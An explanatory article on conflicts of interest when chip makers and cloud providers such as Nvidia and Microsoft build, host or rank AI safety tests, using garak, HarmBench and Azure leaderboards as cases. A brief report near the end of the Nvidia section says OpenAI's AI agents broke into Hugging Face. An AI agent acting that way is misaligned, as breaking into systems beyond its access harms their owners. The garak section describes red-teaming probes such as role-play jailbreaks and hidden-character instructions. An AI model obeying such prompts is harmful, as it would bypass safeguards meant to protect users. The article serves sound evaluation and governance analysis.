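# Conflicts of Interest When AI Supply Chain Firms Build the Safety Tests

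## Who tests AI models, and what counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest arises in AI safety testing when an organisation that helps to produce a test gains or loses from the result. This is common, because the firms that build and sell AI also write, fund, host or own many of the tests that others use to judge its safety. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, business customers use them to choose one, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them.

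An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed list of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models.

### The supply chain and its interests

The AI supply chain has three layers. Chip makers, of which Nvidia is the largest, sell the processors that train and run AI models. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon buy those processors in bulk, rent out time on them, and sell business customers access to models from many companies. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and sell subscriptions and other paid access to them. The layers overlap. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models, and some firms own shares in companies in another layer.

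A developer wants its own model to pass and may be glad if a rival's fails. It also has some interest in accurate results, because a fault that testers miss can lead to an expensive accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists early warning of such faults among the benefits of outside audits for developers.

A cloud provider wants the models it sells to pass, but has less reason to care which ranks highest unless it owns part of one developer or earns more on one model than on another. A chip maker sells to nearly everybody and gains when AI sales grow. It would lose much more from a test that persuaded banks and hospitals to delay buying AI than from one model's poor score. Unless it owned shares in a particular developer, a chip maker that biased a test would probably do so mainly through the choice of risks and how alarming the results seem overall,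 and less through the ranking of models.

In the economics working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the incentive to shape a benchmark grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how open the design process is to influence. The stakes are rising. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission outside compliance audits from 2028.

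### One test from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot would help a criminal break into a hospital's computer network. Most real tests follow the same steps as this hypothetical one.

Someone has to choose which harm to test for, and the group has picked hospital break-ins over, say, the chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers who talk to it every night. A firm that influences this choice can steer it towards a danger its model handles well, and the test results will still be accurate. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that developers largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a promise while important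 risks go unexamined.

The author next chooses the tasks, perhaps 100 requests ranging from reading a map of the network to writing working attack code. If every task is so hard that all models fail, the zero scores look reassuring but give the hospital no useful information. Dropping tasks can also change the result. Suppose the chatbot refuses 90 of the 100 requests and helps with 10. The author then drops 20 tasks as unrealistic, and 8 of them happen to be ones the chatbot helped with. The chatbot has now refused 78 of the remaining 80 requests, so its refusal rate has risen from 90 to 97.5 per cent without anyone falsifying an answer.

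Esposito and Zhang put this into a formula. The weight of a task in the final score is

ω = ω₀ + λℓa

where ω₀ is the weight the task would have had anyway, ℓ is the effort that a firm spends on influence, λ is how far the design process yields to such effort, and a records whether the task favours the firm. Dropping a task amounts to setting its weight to zero, and they think this kind of selection likelier in practice than any fiddling with weights. Theirs is a model of incentives; it does not measure how often firms act on them.

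The group also needs computing power and access to the chatbot. The developer might offer the version customers use, with its safety filters on, or one with the safeguards removed. Only the version without safeguards can give an idea of the worst that a determined criminal might extract, but Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. A cloud provider that lends the computing power can also affect the result, because the amount it lends limits how many attempts the group can make.

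Running the test involves dozens of small decisions about the wording of requests, the number of tries and the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more or less random. Outsiders can repeat the test to show how much a result depended on such details, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. A half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability makes a model look safer than it is. The developer may also see the questions as they arrive and train its next model on them. Some testers therefore keep a hidden test set, and MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google staff say the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

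Then someone scores the answers. If the chatbot listed every stage of the break-in but left out one command, a strict scorer would count that as help and a lenient one would not. The scorer is often a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers, so whoever picks the judge model and writes its instructions decides how strict the scoring will be.

The last step is publication. The developer can report the refusal rate in its system card, the document published with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, and leave out the runs that went badly. Brundage and colleagues note that readers of public documents often cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding, and some system cards do not name the outside evaluators.

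These steps are harder to separate than the sequence suggests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a score properly can require knowing in detail how the test was built, and that building some tests takes as much access to the model as running them. Giving the final step to an outsider may therefore achieve less than it appears to.

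### Conflict, bias and independence

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies described it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest*. The UNM Health Sciences Center in New Mexico explains that finding a conflict does not imply that the person has behaved unethically. It is a reason to check a result, which may still be sound.

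Bias is a fault in the result itself. Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here, s is the published score and q is the model's true quality. The term ε is random noise, which matters less as the benchmark's validity, B, increases. The remaining term, ξ, is the bias, a predictable gap between the score and the true quality. Conflict of interest is not a term in the equation, but it gives a reader grounds to suspect that ξ is not zero and to make a fair guess at its direction. Bias can also occur without a conflict, for instance when a university's test questions leak into training data and models memorize the answers.

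Independence concerns the arrangements under which testers work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators can use their own judgement to choose methods and interpret results, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They also require that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. A tester may still be fair without being independent, and independence does not guarantee correct results. The international standards body ISO makes a similar distinction by listing "impartiality" and "independence" as separate terms in its 2020 vocabulary for product testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for outsiders who work inside a developer: full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, no significant commercial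 ties and no payment that depends on the outcome.

Product testing also has a simpler classification. First-party testing is done by the maker, second-party testing by a customer or business partner, and third-party testing by a body with no stake in the product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies this scheme to AI, with developers as first parties, their contractors as second parties, and third parties free of commercial and contractual ties. Many people in the industry use the terms more loosely. For example, the Frontier Model Forum includes among its "third-party" assessors outsiders whom a developer brings in to add capacity to its own testing team. Under the California report's definitions, they are second parties. The contract behind an evaluation is therefore a better guide to the evaluator's independence than the label.

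### Five kinds of tie

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a firm writes a safety test for its own product or its customers' products. Thurnherr and colleagues worry about this most where governments base their rules on the same tests.

Funding influences testers more slowly. Even a tester on a flat fee may hope for another contract, and a developer that can choose its tester can hire someone else next time. Other industries usually treat it as a warning sign when a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below that share, because there are so few leading developers to audit. Selling other services to the same client makes the conflict worse, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that no organisation should both serve a developer and later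 audit it. Some funding ties are modest and disclosed. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert state in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that Google supported their project, so readers can allow for Google's interest in how much access outsiders get.

A firm can own the testing company, the benchmark and its questions, or part of the developer whose model is being tested. A benchmark's owner can decide which tasks to retire and when, so it keeps its influence long after the original authors have left.

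A firm can also supply a tester with resources, such as early access to a model or compute credits (free or discounted use of its machines). The firm doesn't pay the tester, but the tester knows that the firm can usually end the arrangement.

Personal ties include shares, past jobs and family. Many of the people best qualified to audit frontier AI hold shares in the companies that make it, according to Brundage and colleagues, and former employees of a private company cannot always sell theirs quickly. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar any evaluator whose immediate family holds such shares. They add that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same social circles and tend to think alike about which risks matter, which a register of shareholdings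 would not show. Personal ties are awkward to deal with because the job that creates one can also give an auditor expertise. Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, and his time at OpenAI gave him knowledge that few outsiders have.

### The argument from scarcity

The best argument against barring interested firms from safety testing is that they have most of the people, models and machines that good tests need, so a ban would leave the public with worse tests or none.

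*Audit Cards* (2025) notes that frontier AI research has moved from universities to companies over the past decade. Writing a task that still challenges the best models takes deep knowledge of a field, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests, and few people have all three. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred very good ones, because they would mostly produce tasks that leading models already solve. In their pay data, the hardest quarter of tasks earned experts a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. The data come from micro1, which recruits such experts and so has an interest in the idea that they are scarce, though the pattern is plausible.

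Before release, only the developer holds the model, and its staff know the model's history better than anyone. Buck, in the forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, suspects that outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and that companies will report the rest. Outside assessment is also short of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that their lightest grade of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding grades several million dollars a year. Charities have helped to pay, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient.

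Governments could pay for tests, but they struggle to hire and keep specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute points to advice from its French counterpart on what to test when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited. Private producers invest too little in benchmarks in Esposito and Zhang's model, because a benchmark benefits everyone who relies on it while its maker captures only a fraction of that value. The remaining funders are firms with some other reason to pay, and they often have a conflict of interest.

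This is a serious argument, and Brundage and colleagues and Thurnherr and colleagues accept most of its facts even though they want more outside testing. But it is weaker than it first seems. Developers' policies cause some of the scarcity, because developers decide who may examine their models and for how long. When government testers in Britain and the United States had access, they found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also launched evaluations on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

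Scarcity also varies between steps of a test. For example, Thurnherr and colleagues say that studying whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology requires biologists but little special access to the model. If only a developer's former staff have the necessary skill, Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring them as subcontractors for a narrow technical job and having someone else lead.

### Four questions to ask of a test

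The name on a report's cover is weak evidence of who controlled the test. One firm may have written the tasks, another supplied the computers, and a third decided what to publish.

What a firm stands to gain depends on its layer of the AI supply chain and on its ties. A firm with several ties may have interests that conflict with each other.

**Is there evidence of bias?** Useful signs include a different score when an outsider repeats the test, or a change of tasks that favours the owner. If the questions and answers are secret, a lack of such signs is only weak evidence that the test is unbiased. Thurnherr and colleagues would then ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test, and how long that would take.

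**Could anyone else have done the work?** In the hospital example, only the developer could have provided the unguarded chatbot, but a hospital's security staff could have written the tasks.

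## A chip maker: Nvidia's testing software and its purchase of Hugging Face

Instead of writing every task themselves, the hospital's security staff could start with garak, a free program that can send a chatbot thousands of hostile requests and record which ones succeed. Staff at the chip maker Nvidia do much of the work on garak. In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and the data for testing them. A user who distrusts garak can change a copy of it, but one who distrusts Hugging Face's owner would find the site much harder to replace.

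### How a garak scan works

Garak is short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The program, described in *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), works much like Nmap, a tool that security staff use to map a computer network by sending it messages and studying the replies.

A user first chooses the system to test. It can be a model on the user's own computer, a paid service such as OpenAI's, or any other program that takes in text and returns text.

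garak then runs its probes. A probe is a set of requests aimed at one weakness. One probe simply asks for malware. Another asks for help with code, in the hope that the model will recommend a software package that doesn't exist, because a criminal could then publish a harmful package under that name. Others hide instructions in characters that people cannot see on a screen, or use the "do anything now" role-play prompts that circulate online. The user can also have garak disguise the requests, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

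Some probes adapt to the replies. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, on conversations that had ended in toxic replies, then let it talk to seven models. GPT-2 drew toxic language from all of them, at rates from 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-3.5, at 2.9 per cent, but with at most 20 conversations per model, that difference could easily be due to chance.

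Next, detectors mark each reply. The simplest ones search for telltale words. For example, a reply containing "successfully jailbroken" counts as a hit for the role-play attack. The detector for invented software checks each package name against public lists of real ones. For toxicity, garak uses a small judge model to score each reply, and anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. All of these detectors make mistakes. A word search misses a failure phrased in a new way, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that measuring a detector's accuracy may require people to label examples again for each new model.

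In the last stage, reporting, garak saves every request, reply and verdict, lists the successful attacks separately, and produces a summary with the worst results at the top. The user picks the scheme for grouping the results, which can change the reported failure rates. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 malware requests and none of 300 requests for ethnic slurs. A scheme that pools both as "harmful content" would show a failure rate of 10 per cent, while one that separates them would show 40 per cent and zero.

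Derczynski and colleagues say it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark. Each user sets up the scan differently, and what counts as a failure depends on what the model is for. A hospital's chatbot should not write attack code, but a security company may want its own model to do so. The probes in the 2024 version were only in English. They also did not cover the system around the model, so a hospital could get a clean report for a chatbot that lets any visitor open patients' records.

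### Who controls garak

Three of the paper's five authors worked at Nvidia. The other two came from the IT University of Copenhagen and the company vijil. The code was then in Derczynski's personal online repository and has since moved to Nvidia's, where the company's staff lead its maintenance. The code's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell copies without asking Nvidia.

Nvidia's broader testing toolkit, NeMo Evaluator, is also open source. It can launch garak, and it adds the ordinary benchmarks that garak leaves out. It runs many existing tests of knowledge, coding and safety through one set of commands and records the settings so that another team can repeat the run. Nvidia has used garak on its own models and listed it among the safety checks for Nemotron-4 340B, a large model it released in 2024. Nvidia was testing its own model with its own tool, although outsiders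 could download both and repeat the scan.

Garak's design shows little sign of bias. Many of its probes come from attacks that academics and independent researchers had already published, and garak runs the same probes on every target if the user keeps the same settings. None of the seven models in the toxicity trial was Nvidia's, so the trial cannot show whether garak favors the company's models.

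The argument from scarcity is also weak here. Garak needs no privileged access to a model, and the adaptive probe used only a very small model to attack the others. A university group could have built the first version. Keeping it useful is harder, because attacks become less effective over time. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers had already used the conversations behind their adaptive probe to train models to behave better, so many targets had probably seen similar attacks. Somebody has to keep finding new ones, and a chip maker can pay people to do that for years without needing the tool to earn money.

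### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

An ordinary garak scan can depend on Hugging Face for both the model under test and the judge model. The judge model in the 2024 toxicity trial came from there. Much other testing also depends on the site. Many benchmark developers publish their questions there as datasets, and research groups use it to run leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score. Hugging Face itself ran a well-known leaderboard for open models until 2025.

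Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). He wrote that the site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, evaluate, adapt and run AI.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users would keep their choice of chips, cloud providers and software, with no requirement to use Nvidia's chips to build on the site. He also said Nvidia could help improve several of its services, including safety and "model evaluation", but didn't explain what that would involve.

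Critics doubt that the site can stay neutral. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) notes that Hugging Face also works with Amazon, Google and the rival chip maker AMD. All three invested in it in 2023, alongside Nvidia, Intel and others. With so many competing shareholders, no single one could easily tilt the site in its own favour. Hugging Face reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia in late 2025. TechSpot puts the purchase price at roughly 86 times Hugging Face's recent annual revenue, so Nvidia presumably wants more from it than its present income. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* suggests that Nvidia has the fairly ordinary motive of increasing demand for its hardware.

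The US Justice Department is looking into the deal. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals. Reuters learned of those questions from two unnamed people. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but did not report the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The inquiry does not establish that the deal would harm rivals, and the reported questions concern competition. They matter for testing because a site that could disadvantage a rival's model in the market could also affect how people judge that model.

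The deal has not closed. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang lost and regained his post as chief executive in the meantime, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said this had not stopped the plan. Users who rely on Huang's promises would be safer if regulators made those promises binding conditions of the sale.

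### What an owner could do

Nvidia does not yet own Hugging Face, so it cannot have used an owner's powers to favour anyone. Those powers would still be considerable.

The owner of a site with 3 million models decides which ones people see first. If the hospital's staff search for a medical chatbot, they will probably test a handful of models from the first page or two of results, and could miss a safer one on page 40. Even an honest ranking can mislead people about safety if it is based on likes, which measure popularity. EconoTimes also reports that Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached the top of the site's most-liked list in September after getting more than 13,000 likes in a month. A small change to how the site displays likes could influence which models people test.

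Default tools could matter more than rankings. If every model's page came with a garak report, buyers who now do no testing would be better off. But garak's list of weaknesses would also become the standard for what counts as "tested" at thousands of companies, though no public body chose that list. Developers would then have good reason to fix the weaknesses garak tests for and neglect others.

Owning Hugging Face could also give Nvidia access to sensitive data. Users can store datasets privately on the site, so a tester might keep a hidden test set there. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face, so access to the test questions would create a conflict of interest. Download figures and search records would also show Nvidia which models businesses were considering, long before the public knew.

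Finally, the owner sets the terms of use. It could remove a dangerous model, which might be sensible, but it could also limit automated testing or raise the price of the computing power that a small research group needs for its leaderboard.

Huang's promises cover chips, clouds and the hosting of other companies' models. His announcement contains no commitment on the order of search results or on Nvidia's access to private test data. Commitments on both would be useful, and fairly easy to make if Nvidia doesn't plan to exploit either.

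### What Nvidia stands to gain

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue, or 93 per cent. Of that, $60.1 billion came from the firms with the largest data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At this rate, Nvidia earns the price of Hugging Face in about 18 days.

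Nvidia also owns shares in some of its customers. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months (Osmonbekov, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, 2026), and its yearly spending on such stakes has risen nearly twelvefold. Its investments in other companies totaled $109.7 billion by late October (webindia123, *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles*, 2026). Both totals include companies that are not AI developers. But Nvidia announced plans in the autumn of 2025 to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Stan reports that it is discussing taking over Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs, or increasing its stake.

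Nvidia could not sell all these shares quickly if a test produced bad results. Its accounts for the end of July listed $36.9 billion of shares in public companies that it was temporarily barred from selling freely.

Nvidia's chip business is still a larger financial interest than its investments. If the investments lost a tenth of their value, Nvidia would take a one-time loss of about $11 billion. If data-centre sales fell by a tenth, it would lose about $8 billion of gross profit every quarter at its current margin of roughly 75 per cent. The same bad news could well cause both losses, and an analyst cited by Osmonbekov calls Nvidia "double exposed" if the AI boom slows.

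Nvidia's public position on regulation fits these interests. It opposes a new AI regulator, and both Nvidia and Hugging Face signed an industry letter urging US policymakers to keep the weights of advanced models accessible. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter its safeguards. According to TechSpot, Huang believes that wider access encourages people to adopt AI, which creates demand for chips and data centres. He may well be right that open models are good for the public too. But a convincing test that showed how easily criminals could strip the safeguards from an open model would weaken the case for a policy that Nvidia wants, so the company would have a conflict of interest if it ever designed such a test.

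### Does selling to everyone make Nvidia neutral?

The usual argument for letting a chip maker test AI models is that it has no stake in which developer wins. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," Huang said in November 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). By this reasoning, a chip maker is better suited than a developer to write tests, and is a better owner of a testing platform than a developer that buys a testing firm.

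The defence is mostly right about rankings. But Nvidia loses business when a customer moves to Gemini, because Google uses its own chips. Nvidia would presumably like its own models to do well, and it will have more money invested in some developers than in others. These interests are reasons to check any ranking Nvidia produces, although for now they seem small compared with its interest in the whole market.

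The defence fails on the question of whether AI in general is safe enough to sell. Suppose 100 banks each plan to introduce a chatbot. If a test shows that one model leaks customers' data, the banks can choose another and Nvidia's sales hardly change. If the test shows that every model leaks data and 20 of the banks decide to wait a year, Nvidia loses a fifth of that business, whichever models the banks had picked. When a test reveals faults across the industry, a developer might at least hope to win customers from its rivals, but Nvidia already supplies most of those rivals.

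None of this shows that garak understates the dangers. The program is designed to make models fail, and a company that wanted to hide the faults of AI would be unlikely to give it away. But a better filter can reduce many of the faults it tests for, such as producing slurs or malware, and Nvidia offers filtering software too. A bank that finds such a fault, fixes it and scans again will probably go ahead with its purchase. garak was not built to test whether people come to depend on chatbots over months of use, or to assess whether a hospital should wait before introducing one. There are innocent reasons for this, since such questions are hard to automate and garak was designed as a security tool. If Nvidia's interests did shape garak, though, the influence would most likely show in what the program leaves out.

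Open code is a good safeguard against some kinds of bias. Anyone can read garak's probes and see how its detectors score replies. If Nvidia added a rule that favored its own models, a competitor could find it and publish the proof, and users could use a corrected copy. The risk of exposure should discourage Nvidia from trying.

Openness helps less with omissions, because a reader can find a faulty probe in the code but will notice a missing one only if they already know what should be there. Most users will also run the program as it comes, and few hospitals employ anyone who could audit it. Developers can also read the probes and train their models to pass them. A hidden test set avoids this problem but can't be publicly inspected, so a careful buyer would want some tests of each kind, preferably from different organisations.

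An open licence does not protect anyone from the owner of a platform either. A rival could copy garak in a minute and, with enough money, every public dataset on Hugging Face, but it would still lack the site's 18 million users. Their habit of looking there first is a large part of what Nvidia is paying for.

Inspection is also less useful for checking claims about products than for checking test code. *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) reports a claim that Nvidia's new agent safety platform could have prevented OpenAI's AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face. The article attributes this claim to an Nvidia executive and not to any independent tester.

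## A cloud provider: Microsoft ranks the models it sells

A hospital that buys its chatbot through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can sort the models by safety before choosing one, using a ranking that Microsoft compiles. Microsoft earns money whichever model the hospital picks, but it also owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and trains its own models, so it has a larger interest than Nvidia in which model ranks highest.

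### How a model gets its safety score

In June 2025 Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of Responsible AI, announced that the company would add safety to leaderboards that already covered quality, cost and speed. The news site Verdict reported that customers would then be able to "just directly shop and understand" what the models could do. The safety leaderboard opened on 20 June, according to *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025).

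The main ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The requests fall into three groups: standard harms, harms that depend on background text supplied with the request, and copyright violations. Microsoft sends the requests to each model and uses HarmBench's own scoring tools to identify harmful replies. The attack success rate is the percentage of replies that are harmful. Microsoft combines the rates for the three groups into one score and ranks the model with the lowest score as the safest.

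Despite the name, Microsoft doesn't use any attacks. It makes each request plainly, which makes it easier to refuse, whereas the original HarmBench test disguised requests using 16 methods of attack, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. The Stanford lab also lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models all do so well that their scores hardly distinguish them. If one model gives 8 harmful replies out of 400 and another gives 12, their scores are 2 and 3 per cent. They could be several places apart in the ranking, although a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

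Two other benchmarks have separate leaderboards. ToxiGen, from Microsoft, tests whether a model can recognise hate speech about 13 minority groups. A model that recognises hate speech may still write it on request. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests knowledge of dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, so a higher score counts as worse.

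Verdict had reported that the new safety metric would use ToxiGen and WMDP, but the main ranking uses neither. Leaving out WMDP probably helps the most capable models, including OpenAI's, because a model that knows more biology will answer more of its questions correctly and so be rated less safe. There is a good reason to leave it out, since a model can know how a toxin works and still refuse to help anyone make it. The decision also suits Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and readers can't tell from the ranking which reason mattered more.

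### Which models appear

Azure's catalogue has more than 11,000 models, and Microsoft says developers at over 80,000 companies use the platform. The leaderboards cover only some of the models, and Microsoft gives priority to those it sells directly. These include every OpenAI model on Azure and what Microsoft calls "specific, selected models from top providers". Microsoft has named Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among those providers, so several of OpenAI's rivals are eligible.

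Anthropic is in a weaker position. In a note on its safety tools, Microsoft states that it has not evaluated Anthropic's models or the open models that Azure takes from Hugging Face. If this applies to the benchmarks too, a hospital that sorts models by safety will not see Anthropic's Claude, however safe it is. A developer could lose as many sales by being absent as by scoring poorly. Microsoft may be testing only the products it is responsible for, since it treats the others as non-Microsoft products.

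In May 2026 the leaderboards were still a preview. Microsoft offered them without a service guarantee and did not recommend them for live business use. The charts show the top ten models in each category, and a longer table appears below them. Some models' pages also include results that the developer reported, so a buyer may end up comparing Microsoft's measurements with a developer's.

### Seller, part-owner and competitor

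Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 (PYMNTS, *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*). Under the new agreement, OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft extended its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is far higher, according to an analysis cited in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Much of this money presumably comes from computing power that OpenAI rents for itself, which a hospital's choice of chatbot would barely affect.

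The agreement also lets Microsoft pursue human-level AI without OpenAI. Microsoft now sells models from its own "superintelligence team" on Azure, alongside OpenAI's. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), acknowledges that many companies that compete with its AI products are also current or potential partners.

Suppose the hospital is choosing between three models. If it picks Mistral's, Microsoft earns its usual share of the sale. If it picks OpenAI's, Microsoft also benefits as a shareholder. If it picks Microsoft's own model, Microsoft doesn't have to share the revenue with another developer. Microsoft therefore has reasons to favour OpenAI's models and its own, and any bias would most likely hurt developers in which it owns no stake. Anthropic may soon leave that group, because Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in the company.

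Amazon and Google have similar ties. Both own shares in Anthropic, sell Claude through their clouds and offer customers tools for evaluating models. Google's Gemini models also compete with Claude.

### What a ranker can choose

Microsoft can influence the ranking by choosing which benchmarks to use, even if it writes none of the questions. Researchers published 102 safety benchmarks between 2018 and early 2024, but only 12 were used in tests of the leading models, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024). There are 171,700 ways to choose three benchmarks from the 102. Stanford's safety leaderboard uses five, including HarmBench and a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

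Microsoft also chooses the test settings. It turns off its content filters for HarmBench and ToxiGen, which probably makes the models look less safe than they would be for a customer who leaves the filters on. A company that wanted to exaggerate the safety of its products would be unlikely to do that. Microsoft leaves the filters on for WMDP, but they do not target dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security. However, its tests use plain requests without attacks, which makes every model look safer than it would be against a determined criminal.

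Then there are the weights. Liu explains that Microsoft combines the results for HarmBench's three groups, but doesn't give the formula. The following example is invented. Two models each receive 400 requests and produce these numbers of harmful replies:

| Group | Requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard harms | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| Harms that depend on background text | 100 | 6 | 10 |
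| Copyright violations | 100 | 19 | 6 |

One way to combine the results is to average the three groups' rates of harmful replies. Model A's rates are 2, 6 and 19 per cent, which average 9 per cent. Model B's are 8, 10 and 6 per cent, which average 8 per cent, so B ranks as safer. The other way is to count all the harmful replies together. Model A has 29 out of 400, or 7.25 per cent, and Model B has 32, or 8 per cent, so A ranks as safer. The order changes because standard harms make up a third of the score under the first method and half under the second.

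Both methods are normal, and a company that favours one model could try both and publish the result it prefers. Microsoft limits this problem by publishing a separate leaderboard for each group. A hospital worried about cyberattacks, for example, can look at the leaderboard for standard harms and ignore the one for copyright.

Customers can also run Microsoft's safety tests on their own chatbots, but here Microsoft chooses the judge model. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the attacks and another scores the replies. To check the scoring, Microsoft had people label 500 English texts for each type of harm. Their labels were usually close to the judge model's for sexual content and self-harm, but less often for violence and hate speech. In describing this check, Microsoft does not say whether GPT-4o is more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards others, which matters to anyone using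 the tool to compare models.

### Would a seller mislead its own customers?

Microsoft has good reasons to rank the models honestly. A hospital may buy its software for decades, and will blame Microsoft if a chatbot Microsoft recommended causes a scandal. Microsoft can also steer the hospital away from a dangerous model and still make a sale, because it sells the safer one too. Liu says that no single public benchmark can cover every aspect of safety, and that the scores may overestimate or underestimate the risks in real use.

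These reasons are strongest when the customer suffers the harm and can trace it to the model. They are weaker when a chatbot helps a stranger plan a poisoning or reproduces a novelist's book, because the victims probably aren't Azure customers. A customer such as a hospital is also unlikely to discover that the model ranked fifth would have been safer than the one ranked first.

Enkrypt AI, which has a rival safety leaderboard, calls Microsoft's leaderboard a step forward but warns that false confidence in a model can be more dangerous than no evaluation. Enkrypt benefits if buyers distrust Microsoft's ranking, but its warning is reasonable, particularly for a test that uses only plain requests.

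Few organisations could afford to test thousands of models, but Microsoft has benchmarked only a selection of its 11,000. The Stanford lab has HarmBench results for 81 models and has released the models' individual replies. Sending 400 short requests to a model is cheap, so a university or consumer group could run this test regularly. Microsoft's position as the seller is harder to copy, and it lets the company show a safety score to buyers who would never look for one.

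A researcher could also check Microsoft's results against Stanford's by comparing the order of the models that appear on both lists, since both use plain requests. Stanford uses a different judge model, so a few differences would not prove bias. But if OpenAI's models consistently ranked higher on Microsoft's list, Microsoft would need to explain why. Without such a comparison, there is no good evidence either way on whether Microsoft's ranking favours OpenAI.

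### Who controls the computers

Cloud providers can also influence tests they don't write or publish, because many testers depend on them for computing power. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding which harms to test, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and access to models the test needs.

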